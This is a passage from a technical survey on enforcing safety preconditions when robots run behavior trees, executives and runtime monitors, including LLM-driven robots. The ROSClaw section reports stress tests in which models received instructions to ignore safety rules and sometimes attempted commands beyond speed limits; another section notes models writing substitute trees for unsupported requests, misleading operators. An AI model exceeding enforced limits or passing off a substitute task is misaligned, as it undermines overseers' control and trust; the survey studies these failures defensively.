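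Rule-based executives are still being built. *Making Robots Play by the Rules* (2025) presents one for ROS 2 that uses the rule-based system CLIPS and has templates that represent ROS messages as facts.

### Deriving the rules from hazards

Mathilde Machin, Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues at LAAS developed SMOF, a safety monitoring framework that starts from a hazard analysis, whereas R2C enforced whatever rules an engineer thought of. With SMOF, the engineer turns each hazard into an invariant over quantities the robot can measure and lists the available interventions, such as applying the brakes. A model checker then searches for a set of interventions that keeps the invariant true.

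Take a weaker version of the folded-arm rule, in which the robot may drive with its arm out as long as it stays below some speed limit. Suppose the robot can brake and can lock its arm, and that its speed can't jump from well below the limit to above it in one step. These interventions work:

| Speed | Arm folded | Arm out |
|---|---|---|
| well below the limit | none | none |
| just below the limit | lock the arm | brake |
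| above the limit | lock the arm | the hazard itself |

Waiting is not enough in the middle row, where the arm is folded and the speed is just below the limit. No single change would lead to the hazard, but if the arm unfolds and the robot speeds up in the same step, it reaches the hazard directly. This case is easy to miss, but a search through all the transitions finds it. It is much like the case of the two requests that arrive a tenth of a second apart.

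Braking all the time would also satisfy the invariant, so SMOF requires that the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work.

### When to take over from an untrusted controller

Runtime assurance calculates how far below the limit to step in, based on how fast things can go wrong. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual design, called Simplex, which has three parts. An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A safe controller is slower but verified. A decision module checks the robot's state every Δ seconds and hands control to the safe controller if the robot could reach an unsafe state before the next check.

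SOTER, their programming framework, looks two periods ahead instead of one, and adds a rule for handing control back:

```
every Δ seconds, in state s:
  if the safe controller is active and s is in the "safer" set:
      switch to the advanced controller
  else if the advanced controller is active and an unsafe state
       is reachable from s within 2Δ:
      switch to the safe controller
```

The second period gives the safe controller time to act. If the check at time 0 passes, the robot is safe until 2Δ whatever the advanced controller does. If the next check, at Δ, fails, a full Δ still remains. The safe controller runs at least once in every such period, so it runs before the robot can leave the safe set.

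Suppose a robot drives toward a shelf at 1 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s², and Δ is 0.1 seconds. A state counts as safe if the robot can still stop before the shelf. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates for 2Δ, or 0.2 seconds. The robot covers 0.22 m, reaches 1.2 m/s, and then needs 1.2²/(2 × 2) = 0.36 m to brake. The decision module therefore has to switch when the shelf is less than 0.58 m away. Checking twice as often reduces this distance to about 0.41 m, so the advanced controller can stay in control longer.

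The same reasoning applies to battery charge. In Desai and colleagues' surveillance drone, the decision module calculates the most charge that any sequence of commands could use within 2Δ. If the charge left after that might not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height, the safe controller lands the drone.

Desai and colleagues prove that a robot with such a module never leaves the safe set. The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller except the range of commands it can send, so that controller could be a neural network or third-party closed-source software. The proof does assume that the safe controller works from every safe state, that the robot's state is known accurately, and that every part runs on time.

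The last assumption failed in Desai and colleagues' own tests. Over 104 hours of simulated flight, a safe controller took control and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In each crash, the decision module switched correctly but the computer didn't run the safe controller soon enough. If the 109 takeovers don't include any of the crashes, the safe controller ran too late almost a quarter of the times it was needed. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent this, but they hadn't tried one. SOTER slowed the drone modestly. The drone finished a short course in 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, but sometimes collided. It took 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 with only the safe controller. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, later moved the framework to ROS and tested it on a simulated surveillance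 task with several robots.

An executive for skills can reject a request at step 4 of its loop more easily than it can cancel a running skill at step 6. A robot that was standing still when a request was rejected stays where it is, but cancelling a running skill requires something to act as the safe controller and bring the robot to a safe state. The brakes can do this for a wheeled base, but a drone has to hover or land, and an arm holding a full glass shouldn't just let go.

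### Declarations in SkiROS2

In SkiROS2, Mayr and colleagues' platform, every skill has a description of this kind, with preconditions, hold-conditions (guards) and postconditions. Any implementation of the skill has to meet this description. The implementation is separate code, often a behavior tree that calls other skills.

*EzSkiROS* (Rizwan, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2025) explains how SkiROS2 evaluates these conditions. SkiROS2 keeps the robot's knowledge in an ontology, a structured record of the things in the robot's world and the relations between them. A request to pick something up has to specify only a gripper and an object. The skill's description requires the gripper to be part of an arm, so SkiROS2 can work out which arm to move.

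This convenience introduces a new kind of bug. If a developer writes "is holding" where the description should say "is part of", the program doesn't crash, but the skill behaves wrongly, perhaps for the first time weeks later. EzSkiROS, a small language embedded in Python, is meant to catch such mistakes shortly before the robot starts. It turns the types in the ontology into Python classes, so that a relation between the wrong kinds of things causes a type error. It also runs the skill descriptions early, with operations replaced by versions that only check their arguments. Where the code depends on values that don't exist yet, EzSkiROS passes in symbolic placeholders, collects the constraints the code places on them, and checks these against the ontology. The same techniques find mistakes in the behavior trees that implement the skills. Each error message points to the line at fault.

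In an initial study, SkiROS2 developers found type checking useful for catching bugs early. It can detect a precondition applied to the wrong type of object, but not a missing precondition. If someone applies `arm_folded` to a gripper instead of an arm, a type check can reject the description before launch. If someone leaves `arm_folded` out of `navigate`, every type is still correct and the robot will drive with its arm out.

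### ROSClaw

Two systems from 2026 put an executive between a language model and the robot. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) connects any of several models to a ROS 2 robot through eight tools, such as publishing a message or sending an action goal. When its validator blocks a call, the model gets a structured reason and has to replan. A log keeps every attempt, including the blocked ones, and a separate emergency stop works regardless of the model.

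On a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, the validator allowed velocity commands of up to 1.0 m/s and 1.5 rad/s, goals for Nav2, and reading from sensors. It blocked everything else, including other command topics and changes to parameters. Cardenas and colleagues then gave four models ten provocative instructions, such as to ignore the safety rules, ten times each:

| Model | Instructions that led to at least one blocked call | Blocked calls per instruction |
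|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 1.21 |

The validator blocked about 249 calls in all, and no call outside the limits reached the robot. This is unsurprising, since the validator only has to compare a number with a limit. How much the models differ under the same limits is more informative.

The models could also read the speed limits in their instructions. When Cardenas and colleagues hid the limits from GPT-5.2, the share of instructions that led to a blocked call rose from 9 to 12 percent. It rose from 14 to 22 percent in ROSA, an older framework to which they added the same validator. Even when the model could see the limits, it sometimes tried to exceed them.

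Some models responded to a blocked command by sending it again and again, a side effect that rejecting PDDL plans doesn't have. These loops made up 19 percent of all failures on ordinary tasks, and 31 percent of Llama 4's. ROSClaw doesn't limit retries yet. An executive for a language model should probably limit them and include in its rejection message what would make the skill acceptable, such as "fold the arm first".

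As it stands, ROSClaw would not enforce the folded-arm rule. Its list of permitted calls includes Nav2 goals, so it would forward `navigate(kitchen)` even if the arm were not folded. The validator can take preconditions as a plug-in, but the experiments didn't include any. Such a plug-in would have to read the joints itself, because the models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average for each turn, and the arm data a model started with would be at least that old when its call arrived.

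### The governance layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller executive, called a runtime governance layer. Every skill comes with a manifest. The manifest for `grasp_object` lists two preconditions (`object_visible` and `arm_ready`), one postcondition, the permissions the skill needs, its risk level, and a way to undo the grasp by releasing the object and retracting the arm.

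A request first goes through capability admission, which checks that the skill exists and that the agent may use it in the current environment. A policy guard then checks the parameters and can allow the request, deny it, pass it to a person, or change it, for example by lowering the speed when people are nearby. During execution, a watcher looks for violations, and a recovery manager decides whether to retry, undo the skill, or stop. The last two parts are a log and an interface for human approval.

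Qin and colleagues prove that no request reaches the robot without passing both checks. The proof is short because it assumes that the layer is the robot's only source of commands. Making that assumption true on a real robot is harder, and an engineer has to do it in the wiring and network settings.

They tested the layer only in simulation, on a mobile base with an arm, using 1,000 random trials for each method and task. Half of the trials contained an unauthorized request, such as one for a forbidden zone. In the others, something went wrong during execution, such as too much force or a person coming close. They compared the full layer with five alternatives, two of which imitate earlier filters for robots that use language models, AutoRT and RoboGuard:

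| Method | Unauthorized requests blocked | Violations detected during execution | Violations after which the robot carried on | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
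| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The three figures of 96.2 percent are identical because these methods share the same code for admission and policy. The figure shows that checking every request doesn't guarantee checking it correctly. In one breakdown, the layer blocked 490 unauthorized requests and let through 17, all of which had gone through both checks without the rules catching them. It didn't reject any of the 493 legitimate requests, but the simulation separates legitimate from unauthorized requests much more clearly than a real workplace would.

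The 61.3 percent detection rate is very weak evidence of how well a watcher would work on a robot, because Qin and colleagues set the probability that the simulated watcher detects a violation. They set it separately for each environment, at an average of 0.60. When they raised it to 1, detection rose to 96.4 percent. When they set it to 0, the robot carried on after only 79.6 percent of violations, compared with 100 percent for the filters that have no watcher, so part of the layer's advantage on this measure must come from something other than detection.

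The watcher did worst with people coming close, catching 24.8 percent of cases. It reacts to them in only one of the four environments, the one labeled as shared with humans. Someone could change that setting, but a safety rule could realistically fail this way, with the robot running under a profile that switches the rule off.

The checks before execution took about half a microsecond, counting only the decision itself, made inside one Python program. Qin and colleagues expect ROS 2 to add 100 to 500 microseconds per service call. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor, which sent real messages, added several milliseconds per action.

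Neither set of experiments tested an ordinary precondition. The ROSClaw experiments concerned speed limits and permitted interfaces, and the unauthorized requests here involved permissions, zones and objects. The manifest can include `arm_ready`, but no reported trial shows what happens when an agent requests a grasp and the arm isn't ready.

### Tree, monitor and executive side by side

| | Behavior tree | Runtime monitor | Executive |
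|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | its own conditions, its blackboard and the skills it started | the messages on the connections in its configuration | every request and who sent it, the declared conditions, the robot's state and all active skills |
| What it can stop | its next skill, and a running one if the guard is in a reactive sequence | a message before delivery, and a running action by cancelling it | any requested skill before it starts, and any skill it has started |
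| How it fails | someone leaves out the condition or puts it under a sequence with memory, or another program starts the skill | a command takes a path that nobody listed, or sensor messages reach the oracle late | a declaration lacks the precondition, a program has its own connection to the motors, or the executive crashes |

A behavior tree, an executive and a runtime monitor can work together. The tree's `Navigate` leaf can send its request to the executive instead of to Nav2. If the executive rejects the request, the leaf returns failure, and a fallback in the tree can respond by folding the arm. A monitor on Nav2's action can reject any goal that didn't come from the executive.

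If the executive crashes, skills that haven't started are harmless, since nothing else may start them, but a running skill becomes dangerous because its guard is no longer checked. Nav2, for example, will still finish the drive. Qin and colleagues' layer is designed to halt all actions if it fails, but a crashed program can't send the halt command. The programs that move the robot therefore have to detect the failure themselves, for example by stopping when they have received no message from the executive for half a second. At 1 m/s, that delay can add as much as half a metre to the stopping distance. An abrupt halt may be the wrong response for a drone or a robot holding a heavy load in mid-air, so each skill also needs a declared way to stop when the executive is gone.

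## Language models that call guarded skills or write the tree

An executive applies the preconditions in its skill declarations to every request, whoever sends it. With behavior trees, the protection depends on who writes the tree. If a language model only calls skills already built as trees, the engineers who built them decide which preconditions apply. If the model writes a new tree for each task, the tree contains only the conditions the model includes, unless another program requires certain conditions.

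### Prewritten trees in BT-Agent

*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot agent whose language model, the Actor, calls skills one at a time and never writes a tree. It reads the task and the results so far, then names a skill and its arguments. A supervisor, itself a behavior tree, starts the skill and calls the Actor again only when the skill has ended. To photograph a pair of glasses, for example, the Actor looks them up in a stored description of the scene, sends the robot to a viewpoint, surveys the camera images and takes the picture.

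Each skill is a small tree that a developer wrote beforehand, with its guards in a reactive sequence. On a robot with an arm, the skill for driving could look like this:

```
ReactiveSequence
├── NotCancelled
├── WithinTimeLimit
├── Localized
├── ArmFolded
└── DriveTo(viewpoint)
```

The first three guards come from Hübel and colleagues' description, and an engineer would add `ArmFolded`. The sequence rechecks all four on every tick and sends the controller a stop request if one fails. The Actor has access only to a skill called `navigate`, which takes an object and a viewpoint. It can't edit the tree or switch off a guard through the arguments it passes.

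BT-Agent uses preconditions twice. Before the Actor chooses a skill, the framework removes physical skills from the list if their preconditions are false. After the Actor chooses, the framework validates the arguments, checks that the robot has made any observations the skill requires, and rejects the call if something is missing. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done*, a 2026 paper on how language models select skills, treats hiding a skill as a way to prevent mistakes, but not as a replacement for a check at execution. The list can also go out of date while the model is selecting a skill.

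Skills that only gather information stay available even when the robot is not allowed to move, so the Actor can still look around and tell a person what is blocking it.

### Stopping a Spot robot without the model

Hübel and colleagues tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. All the software ran on the robot's own computer, including a 9-billion-parameter language model. An operator had to approve motion. The robot attempted each of five tasks three times and completed 11 of the 15 trials. In one task, it found the right display but misread the small clock faces and reported the wrong time, a kind of error that guards on movement don't prevent.

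A separate set of tests, with three trials for each condition, examined the checks themselves:

| Situation | What the skill's checks did | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| the model asks to press something without surveying first | rejected the press | surveyed and tried again |
| the battery is at a simulated 9% before a drive | rejected the drive | reported the problem and gave up the task |
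| an operator interrupts a drive | stopped the robot | tried the drive again |
| a drive exceeds its time limit (an injected fault) | stopped the robot | tried again and completed the task |
| the battery is at a simulated 5% during a drive | stopped the robot, blocked further motion and made it sit down | reported the problem without trying to move |

The last three situations produced nine interventions during motion. The commanded velocity reached zero a median of 19 ms after the robot's software had accepted the intervention. In the interruption and timeout trials, the model's next action followed after 3.2 to 3.9 seconds. At 1 m/s, a robot would travel about 2 cm in 19 ms, but more than three metres while waiting for the model. This comparison understates the delay of relying on the model, because the supervisor doesn't call the Actor during a drive.

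The 19 ms corresponds roughly to t_halt in the stopping distance, which the earlier example assumed to be 20 ms. It excludes the time to sense a problem and the time Spot's legs take to come to rest after the command. It is also a median of nine trials, so an engineer who needs the worst-case time would have to run many more.

### What the benchmark leaves unmeasured

Hübel and colleagues also compared BT-Agent with three other ways of using a language model, on 161 tasks in a text simulation. Act picks the next command directly, ReAct reasons before picking it, and an adapted version of CaP-X writes Python programs. With the 9-billion-parameter model, BT-Agent completed 54.7 percent of the tasks, and ReAct, the best of the other three, completed 49.7 percent. With a model three times as large, both completed 62.9 percent.

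All four methods used the same skills with the same execution checks, so these differences do not measure the value of the guards. Measuring that would require running one agent with and without its guards and counting how often the robot starts or continues an unsafe action. The text simulation is also easier than a 3D simulator in which perception and motion could fail. Only 57.3 percent of the runs that succeeded in text also succeeded in 3D.

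When a guard fails, the tree can report which one it was without an extra model call. When Hübel and colleagues reduced this feedback to the skill's name and status, success fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. The detail helps because a model that reads "`arm_folded` is false" can fold the arm, while one that reads "`navigate` failed" may send the same call again, as some models did with ROSClaw. If a model still repeats itself, an optional watchdog in BT-Agent ends the attempt after repeated failures of this kind.

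The drawback of this arrangement is that the Actor can use only the skills someone has written. It can call them in any order, but it can't create a new reactive behavior, such as patrolling a corridor while watching for people and turning to face anyone who appears. For that, a developer has to write another skill or the model has to write a tree.

### Contract-grounded synthesis

Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, let a model write the tree but make the robot supply the building blocks. The model runs inside Claude Code, a program that lets it call tools and write code. The robot offers it five tools through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Four of the tools return information:

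- the skill library, with each skill's parameters and the conditions under which it succeeds, keeps running or fails
- the permitted tree operators, such as sequences, fallbacks and conditions
- optional templates, called rootstocks, for common patterns such as searching several places for an object
- the names of the rooms, objects and other things in the robot's world

The first three make up what Salfity and colleagues call the contract. The fifth tool submits a finished tree. A validation gate on the robot checks that the tree parses and uses only permitted operators, that every leaf matches the contract, and that the parameters have the right types. If the tree fails, the model receives the specific errors and can try again, up to five times in the experiments. The model can't change how a skill works or start one without going through the robot's own software.

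In simulation, Salfity and colleagues gave two models 110 tasks, such as searching a pantry and then a fridge for bread. The models were Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial model, and Gemma4:31b, a smaller one that can run on a local workstation.

| Model | Templates | First tree passed the gate | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 110 of 110 | 106 of 110 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | 108 of 110 | 101 of 110 |
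| Gemma4:31b | yes | 99 of 110 | 91 of 110 |
| Gemma4:31b | no | 97 of 110 | 55 of 110 |

As the bottom row shows, almost half of the Gemma trees that passed the gate after retries still failed (50 of 105). Of those failures, 37 stopped with an error or ran out of time, and 13 ran to the end without achieving the goal.

As an example of such a runtime error, Salfity and colleagues mention a robot that tries to grasp an object while already holding one. The gate allows this call because `pick` is a real skill and the object exists. According to *Robot Actions*, part of the documentation for the PyRoboSim simulator, an infeasible action such as picking up a second object fails when the robot attempts it. The skill therefore enforces a precondition that the gate does not check.

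Salfity and colleagues also tested 14 tasks on a Husarion Panther, a wheeled robot with a precompiled version of Nav2 that neither the operator nor the model could inspect. Both models always arrived at a valid tree, and the robot completed every task in the two simpler categories, navigation and reacting to people. On the four longest missions, the scores ranged from 2.5 to 4. Observers judged success and deducted half a point for small deviations, such as spinning continuously instead of panning back and forth.

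The gate checks a tree only against the contract, and no other step checks that it does what was requested. Salfity and colleagues tested this with ten requests that the robots had no skills for, such as calling an elevator. The models refused 5 to 7 of the ten. For most of the others, they wrote a valid tree for something similar, such as driving to the elevator and waiting there. Waiting at an elevator is harmless, but the operator may believe that the robot has done what it was told.

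### A valid tree that drives with the arm out

The Panther's contract has no skills for an arm. Suppose that a robot with an arm offers `Navigate`, `Pick` and `FoldArm`, along with a condition node `ArmFolded` and the usual operators. A person asks it to fetch the cup from the table and bring it to the kitchen, and the model submits this tree:

```xml
<Sequence>
  <Navigate target_loc="table"/>
  <Pick object="cup"/>
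  <Navigate target_loc="kitchen"/>
</Sequence>
```

A gate like Salfity and colleagues' would go through its checks as follows:

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the tree parse? | yes |
| Are all operators permitted? | yes, `Sequence` is |
| Is every leaf in the contract? | yes, `Navigate` and `Pick` are |
| Do the parameters fit? | yes, the table, the cup and the kitchen all exist |

The tree passes, and the robot runs it. `Pick` leaves the arm stretched out over the table, and the second `Navigate` sends the robot toward the kitchen door with the arm still extended. The contract permits `ArmFolded`, but no check requires it. If the robot hits nothing, the task still counts as a success.

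A model that includes the required condition can still place it badly. In the simulated robot's contract, the model can set a sequence's `memory` to true or false, and the gate accepts either setting. When `memory` is true, an `ArmFolded` condition in front of `Navigate` no longer works as a guard.

The program that runs a behavior tree enforces a correctly placed condition on every tick, but whether the condition is in the tree depends on the model, just as following a rule in the prompt does. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) gave written guidelines to a coding agent that wrote behaviors for Pepper, a humanoid robot. One guideline requires safety constraints to be visible in the behavior script instead of hidden in the Python code underneath. With the full set of guidelines, the agent put four times as much of the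 behavior's logic into the script as into Python, compared with about equal amounts without them. But no program rejects a script that ignores the safety guideline, so compliance still depends on the agent.

### BTGenBot-2, CommandSwarm and InstAgent

Other systems in which a language model writes the tree have the same gap, and one of them also lets the model remove an existing condition.

In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a small, one-billion-parameter model on 5,204 pairs of task descriptions and behavior trees. The model receives a task and a list of the robot's actions and writes a tree for BehaviorTree.CPP. A validator then checks the XML and compares every node and action with a closed list. If it finds an error, the model must generate the tree again.

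A second validator works while the robot runs. When any leaf fails, including a condition leaf, the software records the leaf's position in the tree and the contents of the blackboard. If a fallback or retry in the tree can handle the failure, the software does nothing more. Otherwise, it requests a new subtree from the model, checks it with the first validator and replaces the old one with it.

This is useful when a robot can't find a cup, but risky when the failed leaf is a safety condition. Suppose the `ArmFolded` check before `Navigate` fails and the model is asked to repair the subtree. It might correctly add `FoldArm`, but it might instead return `Navigate` without the check, which would also remove the failure. That subtree would pass validation because it contains only listed nodes, and the robot would drive with its arm out. Izzo and colleagues report no such case, but they describe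 no validator check that would prevent it.

Their results measure whether the robot does what the user asked. With no example in its prompt, the model succeeded on 44 of 52 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, and adding both validators raised this to 47. With one example and both validators, it succeeded on 51. Three experts also judged whether each tree matched its task description. A tree without `ArmFolded` could pass this test too, because a request for a cup doesn't usually mention the robot's arm.

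*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) adds an earlier check. It turns spoken or written commands into trees for swarms of simple robots. It first translates the command into English, then runs a safety classifier, a language model that labels the command as safe or unsafe. Another model writes the tree only after this check, and a parser then checks the tree against a list of permitted actions and conditions.

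The classifier can reject a command to ram someone, but it can't tell when a harmless-sounding command like "bring the cup to the kitchen" is dangerous, because that depends on the position of the arm, which it doesn't see. Majeed and Majid did not test the classifier separately. They state that a tree the parser accepts may still do the wrong thing, and they scored the generated trees by their similarity to reference trees and by whether the parser accepted them, not by what the swarm then did. Without examples in the prompt, the parser rejected 28 percent of their best model's trees, so the parser is necessary, but it does not check preconditions.

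In *InstAgent*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2026) have a language model combine skills into trees for teams of different robots. Their software checks that a tree is correctly formatted, that its skills exist, and that the arguments fit. After a failure, the model can revise the tree, for example by adding a check that one robot has handed over an object before the next one leaves. If the revised tree succeeds, the system stores it for later tasks. On 20 tasks with real robots, this stored experience raised the success rate by 15 to 25 percentage points.

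Learning from failures works well when the failure is a dropped object, which does little harm. For the folded-arm rule, the robot might have to collide with something before the system learns the rule. Since the system keeps trees that have succeeded, it could also store one that drove the robot with its arm out and happened not to cause a collision.

| System | Checks before a tree or skill runs | Who decides whether `ArmFolded` applies | What the model can do when a condition fails |
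|---|---|---|---|
| BT-Agent | arguments and the skill's own preconditions | the skill's developer | call a skill again or choose another |
| Contract-grounded synthesis | syntax, operators, skill names, parameters | the model | nothing, until the next task |
| BTGenBot-2 | syntax, names of nodes and actions | the model | rewrite the subtree |
| CommandSwarm | the command, syntax, names of nodes | the model | nothing, until the next command |
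| InstAgent | format, skill names, arguments | the model | revise the tree |

### Putting the condition inside the skill

One way to close the gap is to make `Navigate` a guarded tree, as in BT-Agent, and let the model use it as a leaf in larger trees. The tree for fetching the cup then runs safely unchanged. The first `Navigate` runs, but `Pick` extends the arm, so the second `Navigate` returns failure on its first tick. The sequence fails, and the robot stays at the table with the cup in its gripper.

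This protection would also remain if BTGenBot-2's model replaced the subtree, because the new one would still have to call `Navigate` to move the robot, and `Navigate` would still check the arm. The engineer doesn't need Nav2's source code to add this check. On a robot like the Panther, the leaf that the contract calls `Navigate` can be a small wrapper that checks the arm, sends the goal to Nav2 and cancels it when the guard fails. Every other skill that moves the base needs the same wrapper, because a model whose `Navigate` keeps failing may well call `Spin`, `MoveForward` or `BackUp`, which are also in the Panther's contract.

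When a condition is hidden, a person reading the tree can't see it, which is the problem Berenz and colleagues' guideline is meant to prevent. The language model isn't given the condition either, so it will keep writing trees that fail halfway through the task. Stating the precondition in the contract's entry for `Navigate` solves both problems. The model can then put `FoldArm` in the right place, and if it doesn't, the skill still won't drive the robot.

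### Rejecting trees without the condition

The other way is to make the gate stricter, so that it finds the mistake before the robot moves. This is not difficult for a plain list of actions. The verifier in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) steps through the plan and tracks facts such as where the robot is, what it holds and which doors are open. It checks each action's conditions before moving past that action, and it rejects a faulty plan if the model can't repair it within a fixed number of attempts. *SAGE* (2026) does something similar for simulated household tasks, and neither check uses a language model. SAGE has about 250 lines of handwritten rules, which state for each verb what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. For example, the robot must have opened a container before it can put something inside.

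The tree for fetching the cup is a plain list, so a verifier of this kind would catch the error. `Pick` makes `arm_folded` false, but the second `Navigate` requires it to be true, so the plan fails at its third step. A tree with fallbacks and reactive nodes can run in many different ways, so a gate has to check its structure instead.

It isn't enough to search the file for the word `ArmFolded`. Consider this fragment:

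```
Fallback
├── ArmFolded
└── Navigate(kitchen)
```

If the arm is folded, the fallback succeeds at once and the robot stays where it is. If the arm is out, the fallback runs `Navigate`. Although the fragment has the condition directly before the skill, the robot drives only when it is unsafe.

A simple rule that excludes such cases is:

```
for every leaf that moves the base:
    accept the leaf only if
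        its parent is a ReactiveSequence, and
        ArmFolded is another child of that parent, to its left
    otherwise reject the tree and name the leaf
```

Under this rule, the leaf gets a tick only if `ArmFolded` has just returned success. The gate also has to reject attributes on the condition node, since `_successIf="true"` would make BehaviorTree.CPP return success without checking the arm. The rule rejects some safe trees, such as one with the condition higher up, but the language model can rewrite those. To accept them, an engineer could have the gate call a model checker such as Serbinowska and colleagues' BehaVerify, but would then have to maintain a model of the skills.

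The tree format can help enforce preconditions. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) restricts a model's output to a fixed grammar and pairs each motion with a condition. That condition checks whether the robot has reached its target pose, not whether the motion is safe. But an engineer could write a grammar that allows `Navigate` only inside a reactive sequence that begins with `ArmFolded`. The model then couldn't write a valid tree that drives the robot without checking its arm.

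Even a strict gate misses some dangerous trees. If the contract permits parallel nodes, a model can write a tree that runs a correctly guarded drive and `Pick` at the same time. The guard then stops the robot only after the arm is extended. To prevent this, the gate would have to reject parallel branches whose skills conflict, or the skills would have to go through an executive that tracks what else is running.

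If an engineer has time for only one of the two, the condition belongs inside the skill. A gate checks only the trees that pass through it, while a guarded `Navigate` also covers handwritten trees, subtrees that a model rewrites during a run, and any other program that calls the skill. The gate is still worth adding for long tasks, because a rejected tree takes up only a minute or two of the model's time, while a drive that fails halfway can leave the robot standing at a table with a cup in its hand.

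## Models that judge conditions or write safety rules

A guarded `Navigate` checks its precondition no matter what calls it. It can still start an unsafe drive if the predicate returns the wrong value or if nobody wrote the necessary rule. On some robots, models now judge conditions that no joint sensor can measure and write the rules that other software enforces.

### State predicates and perceptual predicates

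`arm_folded` is a state predicate, because a program can compute it from the robot's own measurements. `cup_empty` is a perceptual predicate, because evaluating it requires a camera image and some judgment about what the image shows.

| Predicate | What the program reads | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| `arm_folded` | joint angles | the tolerance is too loose |
| `battery_ok` | the charge that the battery reports | the gauge is miscalibrated |
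| `holding(cup)` | gripper width and force | the gripper holds something else |
| `cup_empty` | a camera image | a stain looks like coffee |
| `person_ready` | images, perhaps speech | the person is reaching for a phone, not the cup |

State predicates are fast to evaluate. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for enforcing rules on agents that use language models, coded predicates took 1.11 ms on average for household robot tasks. State predicates also tend to fail the same way every time, so if `arm_folded` reads the wrong joint, one test with the arm extended will reveal it. A vision model's errors are harder to find by testing, because it may judge nineteen cups correctly and get the twentieth wrong.

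*FEIJOA* (2026), a system for robots that drive and handle objects, checks a skill's effects using the robot's own state where it can. Gripper feedback indicates whether the robot holds an object, and the base pose shows where a drive ended. For effects that need a visual check, a separate model receives only the claim and selected images from before and after the attempt. It doesn't receive the planner's reasoning, so the planner's conclusion that the skill worked can't influence the verdict.

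Sometimes an engineer can replace a perceptual predicate with a state predicate. For example, a force sensor in the wrist can weigh the cup, and a person can press a button when they are ready.

### Condition nodes answered by a vision-language model

In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a vision-language model that takes images and text and returns text, to write both a behavior tree and the conditions to check in it. For a robot clearing a café table, GPT-4o wrote a condition node with the text "cup contains liquid". When the robot reached this node, the software sent the text and the current camera image to GPT-4o, which returned yes or no with a short reason. If the answer was yes, the robot emptied the cup into a bucket before throwing the cup away.

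In ten runs with one cup of coffee and one empty cup, the robot always threw away both cups, but it handled both correctly in only eight runs. In the other two, GPT-4o mistook a coffee stain in the empty cup for liquid, so the robot tilted the empty cup over the bucket. The mistake was harmless there, but it would be dangerous if the robot had to check that a cup contained liquid before heating it. Depending on what the answer permits, the same mistake can be a false pass, which approves a skill although its condition is false, or a false fail, which blocks a skill although its condition is true.

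Wake and colleagues report neither rate and give no response times. GPT-4o never mistook the full cup for an empty one, but ten full cups are too few to establish a low error rate. A model that misjudges a quarter of full cups would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting all ten right.

Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models*, use GPT-4o to check the existing preconditions and postconditions of a robot's skills. GPT-4o receives images from two cameras and a scene graph, which records relations such as whether one object is on, inside or held by another. If the robot is about to grasp a blue block but already holds a red one, GPT-4o reports the precondition as false. A planner that grows trees backwards, as PA-BT does, then makes the robot put the red block down first.

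On a two-armed ABB YuMi robot, the system detected all 16 recorded failures in each of ten repetitions. It also raised no false alarms when Ahmad and colleagues ran each of three tasks ten times without a failure. The repetitions mostly show that the answers are stable, so the evidence that the system gives no false passes comes from only 16 different failures. Without any images, success fell only from 100 to 95 percent, so the scene graph already contained most of the information needed. The paper gives no response times. It leaves conditions that must hold throughout a skill to future work, so GPT-4o does not yet monitor them while the skill runs.

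Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Execution*, present a planner with a mixture of agents, in which several language-model experts answer the planner's questions before it asks a person. In the behavior tree it produces, a condition node follows each action. A vision-language model compares images from just before and just after the action and judges a predicate such as `IsStrawberryInBlender`. The earlier image can help when an added strawberry is hard to spot among other fruit. If the predicate is false, the tree repeats the action, and after three failed attempts in total it alerts the staff.

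Suzuki and colleagues did not evaluate misjudgments separately, so they report no false-pass rate either. They note that a false failure wastes a few attempts at most, whereas a false success sends the robot on to the next step and "is bounded by nothing", so they recommend returning failure when the model is uncertain.

Retries give a false pass more chances to happen. The robot closed the blender's lid in 7 of 10 attempts. Assume that the model wrongly approves 5 percent of failed attempts and recognizes every successful one. Each attempt then has a 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5 percent chance of a false pass and a 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5 percent chance of leading to another attempt. Over three attempts, the chance that the robot switches on an open blender is

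0.015 × (1 + 0.285 + 0.285²) ≈ 2 percent.

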